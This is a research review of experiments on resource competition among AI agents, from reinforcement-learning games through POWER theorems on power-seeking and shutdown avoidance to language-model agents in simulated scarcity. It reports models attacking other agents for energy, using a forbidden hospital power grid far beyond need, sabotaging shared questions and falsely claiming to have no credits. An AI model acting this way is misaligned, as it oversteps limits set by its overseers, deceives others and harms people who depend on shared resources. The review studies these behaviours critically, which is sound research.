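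Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from the study of food sharing in animals. An animal with plenty may let others take some of its food because it would lose more by defending the food than by sharing it. Here, an agent that doesn't share risks losing a trade. They estimate that an agent loses about 0.5 points by giving away half a unit and gains about 4.5 from a successful exchange, so it is better off giving some to an agent that would otherwise spoil the exchange.

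The agent that gives food away has no means of fighting, so it isn't choosing generosity over a fight. The obstruction is more interesting because the designers provided no action for blocking or stealing, yet an agent did both by standing in the right place. It may only have been heading for spots where food was likely to appear, and blocked the trade as a side effect. Either way, removing the beam from a game doesn't remove every way to deny others resources.

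Tolerated theft appeared again in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other. These runs also give the most direct evidence on hoarding. Agents with more food than they could eat often dropped the surplus without getting anything in return, since keeping it earned them no more reward than giving it away. An agent that valued having food for its own sake, or expected to need it later, would have kept the surplus.

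In Garbus and Pollack's experiments, agents guarded food they could trade. When the researchers made one trading partner try to cheat, the other took back its offer every time. The pairs defended less reliably against outsiders, and an agent the researchers controlled stole from seven of the eight pairs it targeted.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may behave well or badly only because they have adapted to one another. Melting Pot, the collection of test games that includes the walled orchards, checks for this by placing trained agents among agents they have not trained with and allowing no further learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports scores for the first version, from 2021.

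In two of the games, nine players claim pieces of territory by touching them or by firing a claiming beam at them. A claimed piece starts to yield points after 100 steps, at an average of 0.01 per step, so one claimed at the start of a 1,000-step game earns its owner about 9 points. Each player also has a weapon. One hit removes another player for the rest of the game and frees all the territory that player had claimed. Two hits on a piece of territory destroy it permanently.

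In the Territory: Rooms version, each player starts in its own room and has to break through a wall to invade a neighbour. The designers tested trained agents against a population of aggressors. The aggressors received the ordinary reward for holding territory, but they had trained alongside agents rewarded for extreme aggression.

| Average score per tested agent in Territory: Rooms | A3C | V-MPO |
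|---|---|---|
| With the agents it trained with | 236.3 | 54.4 |
| Eight tested agents and one aggressor | 186.4 | 128.0 |
| One tested agent and eight aggressors | 27.3 | 5.7 |
| With copies of itself | 230.2 | 56.0 |

The aggressors are the best evidence in these studies that agents remain aggressive when placed with unfamiliar agents. The designers describe them as fairly aggressive, though still mainly interested in territory, and they remained aggressive enough in these encounters to ruin most visitors. They had the same reward function as all the other agents, so the difference came from the agents they trained with. An explanation based on reward structure therefore has to treat other agents' behaviour as part of that structure.

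The table gives scores but not the number of shots, so the extent of the carry-over is an inference. It also can't show whether aggressors would keep shooting when shooting harmed them. Against other aggressors, shooting first may be sensible. An agent trained to live among aggressors scored 273.4, more than the A3C agents scored among peaceful agents, and the designers suggest that a visiting agent does best by moving in after the aggressors have shot one another.

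The A3C agents' high score with familiar partners suggests that they mostly stayed out of one another's rooms, even though invading could have earned them more reward. V-MPO agents scored far lower under the same rules, but their score rose from 54.4 to 233.3 when they shared rewards equally, which suggests that conflict had lowered it. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gap between the algorithms could partly be due to chance.

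In the open orchard, selfish V-MPO agents averaged 16.3 apples each. Agents acting at random averaged 30, because they harvested too inefficiently to strip the patches. Agents with shared rewards averaged 65.7, but their restraint didn't help them against unfamiliar agents that lacked it. Their score fell to 24.5 with two unfamiliar shooters among the 16 players and to 13.4 with six, slightly below the score of selfish agents playing with the same number of shooters.

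In orchards with walled rooms that one player can defend, selfish agents outscored agents with shared rewards, the reverse of the ranking without walls. Selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 with familiar partners and 81.2 when four of them joined twelve shooters, while agents with shared rewards dropped from 26.1 to 4.7. The selfish agents' skill at guarding a doorway presumably also worked against intruders they had never met.

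Agapiou and colleagues have since expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 test situations, and they trained each algorithm three times per game. They also recommend measuring how newcomers affect the resident agents, as a rough guide to how such newcomers might affect people. In the 2021 tests, resident agents generally scored higher when the newcomers had trained with shared rewards.

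### How much competition is left

Shooting depends more on the details of the environment's design than over-harvesting or obstruction does. Selfish agents stopped shooting when a hit fined the target instead of removing it. Over-harvesting is harder to eliminate because it can happen without a weapon, as long as neighbours will eat whatever an agent leaves. Changing the reward reduced over-harvesting, but only when most of the group shared the new reward or a few agents policed the rest at a large loss of reward. In a minority of runs, agents still obstructed others after the weapon was removed.

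The reward structure explains most of these results, if that includes indirect effects the designers didn't foresee, such as the value of blocking a trader's path. The results are less of a problem for default convergence than they may seem, because its defenders also expect agents to drop a tactic that no longer earns reward. None of these experiments gave agents a goal to which food and territory were irrelevant, since even the altruists earned a point for every apple they ate.

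## 2019 to 2022: testing for competition with goals drawn at random

In every game so far, the designers chose a goal for which food, territory or boxes mattered. Default convergence is a claim about most goals, so testing it requires goals that nobody picked. Between 2019 and 2022, a few researchers developed such a test using POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given position if its goal were drawn at random. They proved theorems about POWER for a single agent, then computed it for two agents on a shared grid. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even when their goals were unrelated, but much of this conflict comes from how the experimenters drew the goals.

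### Measuring power over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. To make the idea exact, they use a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with only one agent, and leave the reward function blank. They then fill the blank with many different reward functions, each of which gives every state a number, and average the results:

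POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn at random, V* is the discounted total reward that an optimal agent would collect under R from state s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for starting in s. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

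Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next step will pick the cell with the highest reward within reach. If n cells are within reach, that reward is n/(n + 1) on average.

| Position | Cells within reach | POWER if only the next step counts |
|---|---|---|
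| Corner | 3 | 0.75 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.83 |

The differences shrink as the agent becomes more far-sighted. It can reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere and stay there, so its POWER approaches 0.9 in every cell as γ approaches 1.

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER of any state. Any claim that some states are powerful for most goals therefore needs a definition of "most" that doesn't depend on choosing a favourable distribution.

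### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues define "most" by shuffling rewards. In a simplified example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one room, the right path leads to a choice of two, and the agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. The best reward is in the left room in two of these arrangements and in a right-hand room in the other four, so going right is the better choice in most of them.

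The general proof pairs reward functions. If the part of the world on the right contains a copy of the part on the left, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. Therefore, among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour going right as favour going left. The same argument shows that the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most rearrangements.

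Shutdown is the best-known application. When an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only where it ends up matters. Shutdown is one place to end up, and most environments offer others, so the best policy avoids shutdown for most rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of rearrangements from a half to three-quarters in a toy example with three other places to stay. It suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

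This is the strongest support so far for the "most goals" part of default convergence, since the result holds for every starting reward function and nobody chose one that needs apples or ramps. But it rests on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained agents rarely do.
- It sees the whole state of a world with finitely many states.
- The world has the required symmetry, which irregular randomness can break.
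- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, although designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

The 2022 paper relaxes the first assumption. According to its abstract, power-seeking tendencies also arise in decision-makers that are far from optimal, as long as they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how the training process affects the incentives in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Thorstad argues that the theorems still do not establish the strong convergence claim that arguments about AI risk need.

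The theorems also concern keeping options open, which is milder than denial and can mean leaving things alone. For example, an agent crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. Their model has only one agent, so it couldn't answer these questions.

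Higher POWER also doesn't imply that a state is more likely to be optimal. In one example, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3. The first gives access to more final destinations, but going there is a detour for most goals, and the second is the best choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals. Because POWER measures how valuable a state is on average, using it to predict what an agent will usually do can give the wrong answer.

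POWER can also exceed what an agent could achieve in practice, because it assumes perfect play. A perfect player would buy the winning lottery ticket, but being able to buy that ticket doesn't make a person powerful in the usual sense. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a second version that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. By that measure, the agents in Fruit Market that never discovered trade had less power than the rules of their game allowed.

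### When the players' rewards have a fixed total

Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended the POWER measure to games with several players. In these games, each player draws a goal at random, and then all the players act at once. A player's POWER is the best reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players keep their current strategies.

He proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWERs add up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy.

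The game of matching pennies shows why the sum can be larger. One player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose both always show heads. The first player already wins every round, and the second could win every round by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both toss their coins instead, neither can expect to score more than 0 whatever it does, so the sum is 0. The sum was larger in the first case because the second player was making a mistake it could correct.

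Stavrianos calls the general idea power-scarcity. As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, until one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. This fits the intuition that agents start to fight over resources only once they are capable enough. But the theorem assumes that players are in conflict from the start, as they are in hide-and-seek, so it doesn't apply to the mixed-motive apple games.

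A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places games on a scale from constant-sum games to games in which everyone receives the same payoff. Agents with unrelated goals would fall somewhere in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where. Turner has since added a note to the original write-up, warning that it treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception about how training works.

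### Two agents with unrelated goals

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, studied this question computationally. They placed two agents on a grid. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster.

Measuring POWER with two agents runs into a problem, because how well one can do depends on what the other does. One could assume that both play a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several, each with different POWERs. The experiments avoid this by optimizing the agents in a fixed order:

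1. Draw a reward function for each agent. Every reward is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Find the best policy for H while A moves at random. This represents a human who has learned to live in a world without powerful AI.
3. Freeze H's policy and find the best policy for A against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent can expect from every starting position when both follow these policies.
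5. Repeat with many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

This gives two POWER values for every joint state, meaning every pair of positions the agents can occupy. If the two sets of values are positively correlated, the same states tend to be good for both agents. If they are negatively correlated, states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

The first grid had three by three cells, which gave 81 joint states because the agents could stand in the same cell. When both agents always had the same reward function, the correlation between their POWERs was exactly 1 because they received the same reward at every step. H's POWER was slightly higher when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because A had adapted to H and could make better use of the centre's freedom for both agents.

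With unrelated reward functions, the correlation was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and A was in a corner. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default": the agents disagree about which states are useful even though their final goals are not opposed.

They also measured how similar the goals had to be for the conflict to disappear. The two agents received identical reward functions with some probability and unrelated ones otherwise. The POWER correlation reached zero when the rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. Another way of mixing the goals could give a different threshold.

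### A maze with a dead end

The next experiment used a maze with 31 cells. A single short-sighted agent had the most POWER at any junction, but a far-sighted one had the most near the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo then ran the two-agent procedure with unrelated goals, first letting the agents share a cell (961 joint states) and then forbidding it (930 joint states), which allowed each agent to block the other.

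| Discount factor γ | POWER correlation when agents can share a cell | POWER correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Adjacent agents now limited each other's movements, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The ban lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 in one state with the agents side by side, but barely changed it in a comparable state with A farther away.

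The ban made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in the upper right. A's POWER was highest when H stood in that corridor and A was close enough to trap H there, and H's POWER was low in the same states. This pattern appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9 as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, although they don't show the data.

Far-sighted agents in Gathering also attacked more readily, and both results depend on an action that is useful only later. But in the table, the far-sighted pair had less conflict than the other pair when agents could share cells, and the same level of conflict when sharing was banned, so the table doesn't support a general rule that looking further ahead produces more conflict.

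The corridor is the closest thing in this work to the denial seen in the earlier games. The goals were random and no reward function mentioned trapping, yet the chance to trap the other agent was valuable. A's POWER rose because A was able to close the corridor, and it does not show that A actually trapped H. In a reply to a reader, Harris explains that A can close the corridor only by standing at its mouth, which keeps A from moving freely. Averaged over its goals, A did better to keep its options open than to close the corridor.

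Harris expects any agent with a definite goal to behave similarly. It would first gain POWER, for example by moving to a junction, and then give it up as it commits to the one outcome it wants. He suggests checking this by tracking POWER along an agent's path. That would also show how often A carries out the trap, which the averages don't.

### Rewards that depend on both positions

Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that they drew a separate reward for every joint state, so an agent's reward depends on where both agents are. This is their most important design choice. When A takes one step, H faces a completely new set of rewards for the cells around it, even if A is at the far end of the maze.

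If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other's reward. H's POWER would then depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell. Because the joint states include every pairing of cells exactly once, the correlation would be zero for any discount factor. The correlations of −0.5 on the small grid and of −0.54 and −0.32 in the maze therefore all depend on the decision to tie rewards to both positions.

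But that decision doesn't explain why the correlation is negative, since A's goals are unrelated to H's and A is as likely to help H by accident as to harm it. The order of training seems to explain the rest. One can work this out on the small grid for agents that care only about the next step. H has planned for an A that moves at random. For each step H could take, it averages its reward over all of A's possible steps, then picks the step with the best average. The more steps A could take, the closer these averages are to 0.5, and the less H gains by choosing among them.

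| H's position | H's POWER with A in a corner | With A at an edge | With A in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Edge | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

A knows which step H will take, so it picks the best cell within its own reach. Its POWER is the same as for an agent alone on the grid (0.75, 0.80 or 0.83), wherever H stands. Across all 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.6.

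This simple calculation reproduces much of what Harris and Suo found. In their maze, moving A from a corridor to a junction lowered the short-sighted H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653. In the calculation, if H has four possible steps, giving A four instead of three lowers H's POWER by a similar amount, from 0.67 to 0.65. Harris and Suo also report that A's POWER hardly depended on H's position, and suggest that this is because A can exploit H's fixed policy.

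In the calculation, A takes nothing from H and has no reason to hinder it. H does worse when A has more options only because H can't tell where A will go. If H could foresee A's step, H's POWER would again be 0.75, 0.80 or 0.83, wherever A was. At least for short-sighted agents, then, the negative correlation arises mostly because one agent can't predict the other, and calling it competition is misleading. The calculation doesn't extend to far-sighted agents, whose policies interact over many steps.

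A defender of default convergence could answer that rewards over joint states are the right choice. People care about what others do as well as where they themselves are, and a goal picked with no outcome favoured in advance, as Tarsney supposes, would cover the whole state of the world. But when the reward for each joint state is drawn independently, a step by A changes H's reward as much as a step by H does. Ordinary goals depend less on what others do. Someone who wants to build a house cares if a neighbour takes the timber, but not which way the neighbour walks to the shops. Goals drawn independently give each agent a reason to want control over the other's every movement, so the choice of goals comes close to deciding the result.

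The results with the ban on sharing cells are more informative because the agents can then block each other. Changing only that rule moved the correlation for far-sighted agents from −0.32 to −0.45, so the difference of 0.13 must come from the rule. Part of the corridor's value may still come from the joint rewards, since an agent whose reward depends on the other's position gains by holding the other in place.

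If rewards depended only on an agent's own cell, agents would gain less from confining each other. Two agents with unrelated goals would share a favourite among the 31 cells in only one draw in 31 on average. The loser could then take its second-best cell, which is worse by 1/32 on average, so the average loss over all draws would be about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could lose more if the other stood in a narrow passage on its route, so it would still have some reason to confine the other. Harris and Suo report no run with rewards of this kind, although it would be the most useful control.

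### An opponent that never adapts

H keeps the policy it learned while A moved at random, so it can't adapt to A and will walk into the dead end even if A always shuts it in there. If H could keep learning, it might avoid the corridor or reach the entrance before A, which would make the trap less useful to A. Self-play is designed to allow such responses. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers learned to box surf after the hiders began locking the ramps.

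Harris and Suo freeze H deliberately, to model a human facing a system that learns far faster. The set-up suits that extreme case but is little help in understanding agents of similar ability, where Bostrom was least sure that his thesis applied. Tarsney argues that convergence results are more likely to predict what artificial agents do when they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The maze gives A something close to that.

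Early tests by Harris and Suo suggested that A's behavior during H's training also affected the results fairly strongly. H ended up easier to exploit if A had followed a fixed, predictable routine during training than if A had moved at random. Harris and Suo used only random movement in their published experiments and recommend studying the alternatives systematically.

The grids are small enough for the experiments to compute the best policies exactly, so neither agent is a trained neural network. This removes the accidents of training that decided whether agents in other games found tagging, trade or ramp defence. The results describe what would be worthwhile for an agent, but they can't show that an agent learning by trial and error would discover it.

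A correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes in POWER are. It can be strongly negative even when the agents' POWERs vary only slightly from state to state. Moving A to a junction, for example, lowered H's POWER by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation gives equal weight to every joint state, including states the agents might rarely visit when pursuing their goals.

Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of experiments, not on a systematic investigation. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust but say they could be wrong, and that it would be more useful to find settings where it doesn't occur. They also point out that real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest, whereas they drew every reward evenly between 0 and 1. This difference might matter a great deal, because agents whose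 goals happened to share a very valuable cell would have much more to fight over, while most other pairs would have almost nothing.

To make such tests easier, Gladstone AI released its code as a free toolkit called POWERplay, which can reproduce every figure from the experiments. The company hoped that a capable graduate student could repeat the earlier runs within an hour and have new results within a week. Published studies that use the toolkit are hard to find. The two most informative changes, rewards that depend only on an agent's own cell and an H that keeps learning, remain untested.

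## 2024 to 2026: language-model agents in simulated scarcity

Since 2024, researchers have placed large language models in worlds similar to the apple games, where agents can gather, share or attack. In a 2025 experiment with two starving agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, while five of the other seven models never attacked. Adding one sentence that called the situation a game cut GPT-4o's attacks to one trial in six.

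### Where hostility can come from without a reward

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, then trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. In these simulations, a program describes the situation in a text prompt, and the model replies with an action. The network usually learns nothing from the game, so no reward function makes attacks more likely after they bring in food. Tagging in Gathering was indirectly rewarded in this way.

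Hostility must therefore have another source. Human writing contains many stories about starving people who turn on each other, and a model may continue such a story when the prompt resembles one. The prompt may also suggest an attack by listing it among the possible actions. Later training can also make a model more careful about harm or more determined to finish a task. An experimenter who sees only the replies can't easily tell these influences apart.

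Language models are in one respect a better test of default convergence than the earlier agents, because they can in principle reason, like Omohundro's chess robot, that a rival's food would be useful. But they may also have learned from their training text how agents in such arguments are supposed to behave. The reward-structure explanation also has to change, since it can no longer be based on reward. The question is now whether the rules make an attack worthwhile for an agent pursuing the goals described in the prompt.

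### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world modelled on Sugarscape. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

In the prompt, agents are given no goal and are never told to survive, but they are warned that an agent without energy will die and told that killing others is a way to get their energy. They are also asked for their "thoughts and feelings" at each step. Preliminary runs with milder wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results.

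In the two-agent trials, the agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour immediately would give it up to 20 more. The agents see only nearby cells, so they can't know that an attack can only delay death. In many trials, the two searched for food together until both died.

The same researchers also ordered agents to fetch treasure from across a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. The table shows the percentages for both experiments as trials out of six.

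| Model and version date | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
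| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, such as 83.3% for both GPT-4o's attacks and Claude 3.5 Haiku's sharing, but don't state the number of trials. Their figures are consistent with six trials per cell. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared 0.333 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches sharing twice in one trial and never in the other five.

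With only six trials, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence about a game had no effect. A model that attacks in four trials out of ten would still make no attacks in six trials about one time in twenty, so the zeros don't establish that a model is peaceful. The models were also between one and a half and two years old by December 2026.

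The added sentence was "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami suggest that it made GPT-4o attack less because the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct and not strategic play. That is possible, but GPT-4o may also have been continuing one kind of story when the prompt read like an emergency and another when it read like a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with or without the sentence. The results table shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when the sentence was added, but the accompanying discussion describes the reverse.

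The energy rules were identical under both prompts, so they can't explain the change in GPT-4o's behaviour. If the effect is real, it counts against any account in which the rules alone determine what agents do. It counts equally against default convergence, because an agent that had worked out the value of its neighbour's energy should reach the same conclusion in a game.

### What "survival instinct" can mean

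An agent has a survival instinct in a weak sense if its actions tend to keep it alive. Most of the agents in this simulated world do, since they look for food and eat it. An agent has one in a stronger sense if it values its own survival and protects it across different situations. Omohundro makes a different claim, that agents seek survival as a means to some other goal, and the two-agent prompt gave the agents no such goal.

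The poison experiment is some evidence against the stronger sense. If a single instinct were behind both results, the models that killed for energy should also have refused to cross the poison. Only GPT-4o did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but refused the order in four of six trials. When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed, so the refusals seem to be a response to the danger.

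Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their results don't support this well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro. Who trained a model, and how, may matter more than its size.

### Whether scarcity makes agents more aggressive

Scarcity had a large effect on the apple-gathering agents of 2017, but its effect on language-model agents is less regular. When Masumori and Ikegami ran a larger world with food for 1,000 steps, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This suggests hunger makes GPT-4o more aggressive, but the larger world also had many more agents and allowed them to reproduce.

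*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity more directly. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, shared a small grid and had to consume a fixed amount of food each turn to stay alive. Their possible actions included gathering, trading and attacking.

| Food each agent needs per turn | Attacks | Trades | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
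| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

Attacks fell as the cost of living rose, mostly because the agents died sooner. Attacks made up about 12 or 13 per cent of all actions at the lowest cost of living and about 9 per cent at the highest. Agents under more pressure were not clearly more inclined to attack.

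But food was scarce in all of these settings. The eight food sites together produced 24 units per turn, and sixteen agents needed 2 units each, so even the easiest setting could feed at most twelve of them. Pasichnyk also ran a variant in which agents competed to reproduce, and no agent attacked. That run had a smaller map, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages, so the lack of attacks could have several causes. Most settings had only one run.

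In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the victims are humans instead of rival agents. Four copies of a model have to survive for 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid and says doing so directly harms people. When resources are scarce, all four agents can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. When resources are moderate or abundant, they start with enough power for the whole game.

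The 11 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never touched the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 19.7 uses per game when resources were abundant and 31.3 when they were scarce, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B went from 18.0 to 21.0. Six of the 11 models showed no significant change with scarcity. Agents almost never gave each other power at any level.

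When resources were abundant, Qwen took about 197 units per game, although four agents could use only 52 between them and already had that much at the start. This is some of the best evidence in these games for acquisition beyond any need, and a defender of default convergence can reasonably cite it. Garbus and Pollack's trained agents, by contrast, dropped food they couldn't eat.

This experiment is weaker evidence of denial. The agents took power that people needed, but nothing suggests they wanted to keep it from anyone. They may have misjudged how much they needed, or treated the most productive action on the list as the obvious choice. The prompt also told them to survive, a goal the two-agent trial did not give its agents.

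### Overfishing without weapons

Language models also exhaust shared resources when they have no way to attack. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, but a stock below 5 tons collapses for good.

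Five agents that each catch 10 tons a month can fish indefinitely and end the year with 120 tons each. If they empty the lake in the first month, as several models did in every run, they average 20 tons.

Of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent and GPT-4 in 6.7 per cent. These models are now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the trend is still informative. Models that were better at other tasks generally fished less destructively, whereas players in the 2017 orchard destroyed the supply by becoming better at harvesting.

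Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. To test this, they added a reminder of what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the reminder includes the largest catch the stock can sustain. It therefore gives the agents a number they would otherwise have to calculate and also prompts them to think about the group, and the improvement could come from either.

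In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In at least one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The game has no beam or fine, so they could do this only by talking.

Later researchers have reused the fishery to study other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how relationships between agents affect cooperation, using models that include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both well over a year old by then. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a related game, treats overuse as a failure of coordination,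 and computes what a single planner could have sustained under the same rules. The behavior in these studies is closer to the over-harvesting that persisted among selfish trained agents after they stopped shooting, and none of it is denial.

### What the prompt tells agents to want

One sentence can change a language-model agent's goal, whereas the earlier experiments required a new reward and many more games. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five open models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every piece of text they generated. An agent without energy shut down until another agent donated some. The models were Gemma 4 E4B, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Some were recent, but all were far smaller than the leading systems.

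Agents prompted to maximize their own energy never donated in the standard version. When prompted to maximize the group's total, Gemma used 29 per cent of its actions to donate, mainly to revive the two largest models, and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Halving the number of available questions had mixed effects, and the three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds under the selfish goal.

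In a further version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3 8B did this, four times and only under the selfish goal. Hansen and colleagues take this to mean that the agents don't prioritize destructive interference. But the rules could also explain why sabotage was rare. An agent gained nothing from it, because its goal was to increase its own energy, not to have more than the others. Letting agents lock a question for their own use, as the hiders locked boxes, would have given them a reason to deny it to others.

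The agents did find a subtler way to gain an advantage. Before each round, they could recommend actions to one another, and agents that solved the same question had to split the reward. Under the selfish goal, they more often steered several others towards one question without assigning it to themselves. This left the other questions free, although some of the recommendations may just have been careless.

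Moral instructions also change behaviour, but not reliably. Mohammadi and Yavari added moral and emotional directions to the prompt for the hospital-grid game. When resources were scarce, these directions only reduced Qwen 2.5 72B's use of the grid from 31.3 to 20.8 times per game. A different system, which described guilt to the agent only after it had used the grid, reduced this to 6.9. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods worked about equally well, with 8.5 and 8.2 uses respectively. When resources were abundant, the prompt directions worked better for both models.

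### Theft and false claims of poverty

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and more than 120 possible actions. Agents needed energy to stay alive and could punch each other, steal credits or burn buildings. The rules, which agents saw in several places, forbade violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding. The experiment therefore tests whether agents obey a ban on hoarding, and can't show how much they would hoard without one.

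Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of those models. The crime counts for the single-model towns come from DigiconAsia, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
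| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 | 7 |

Most of the crime in the mixed town had little to do with resources. Only 24 of the 237 offences were thefts, and the rest were punches and arson, which brought the offender no credits. Some of this violence may have been meant to frighten rivals away from something useful, but it is impossible to tell from the totals. In another simulated world, *TerraLingua* (2026), two agents became increasingly hostile after repeated thefts of energy, until one withdrew and the other kept watch for further attacks.

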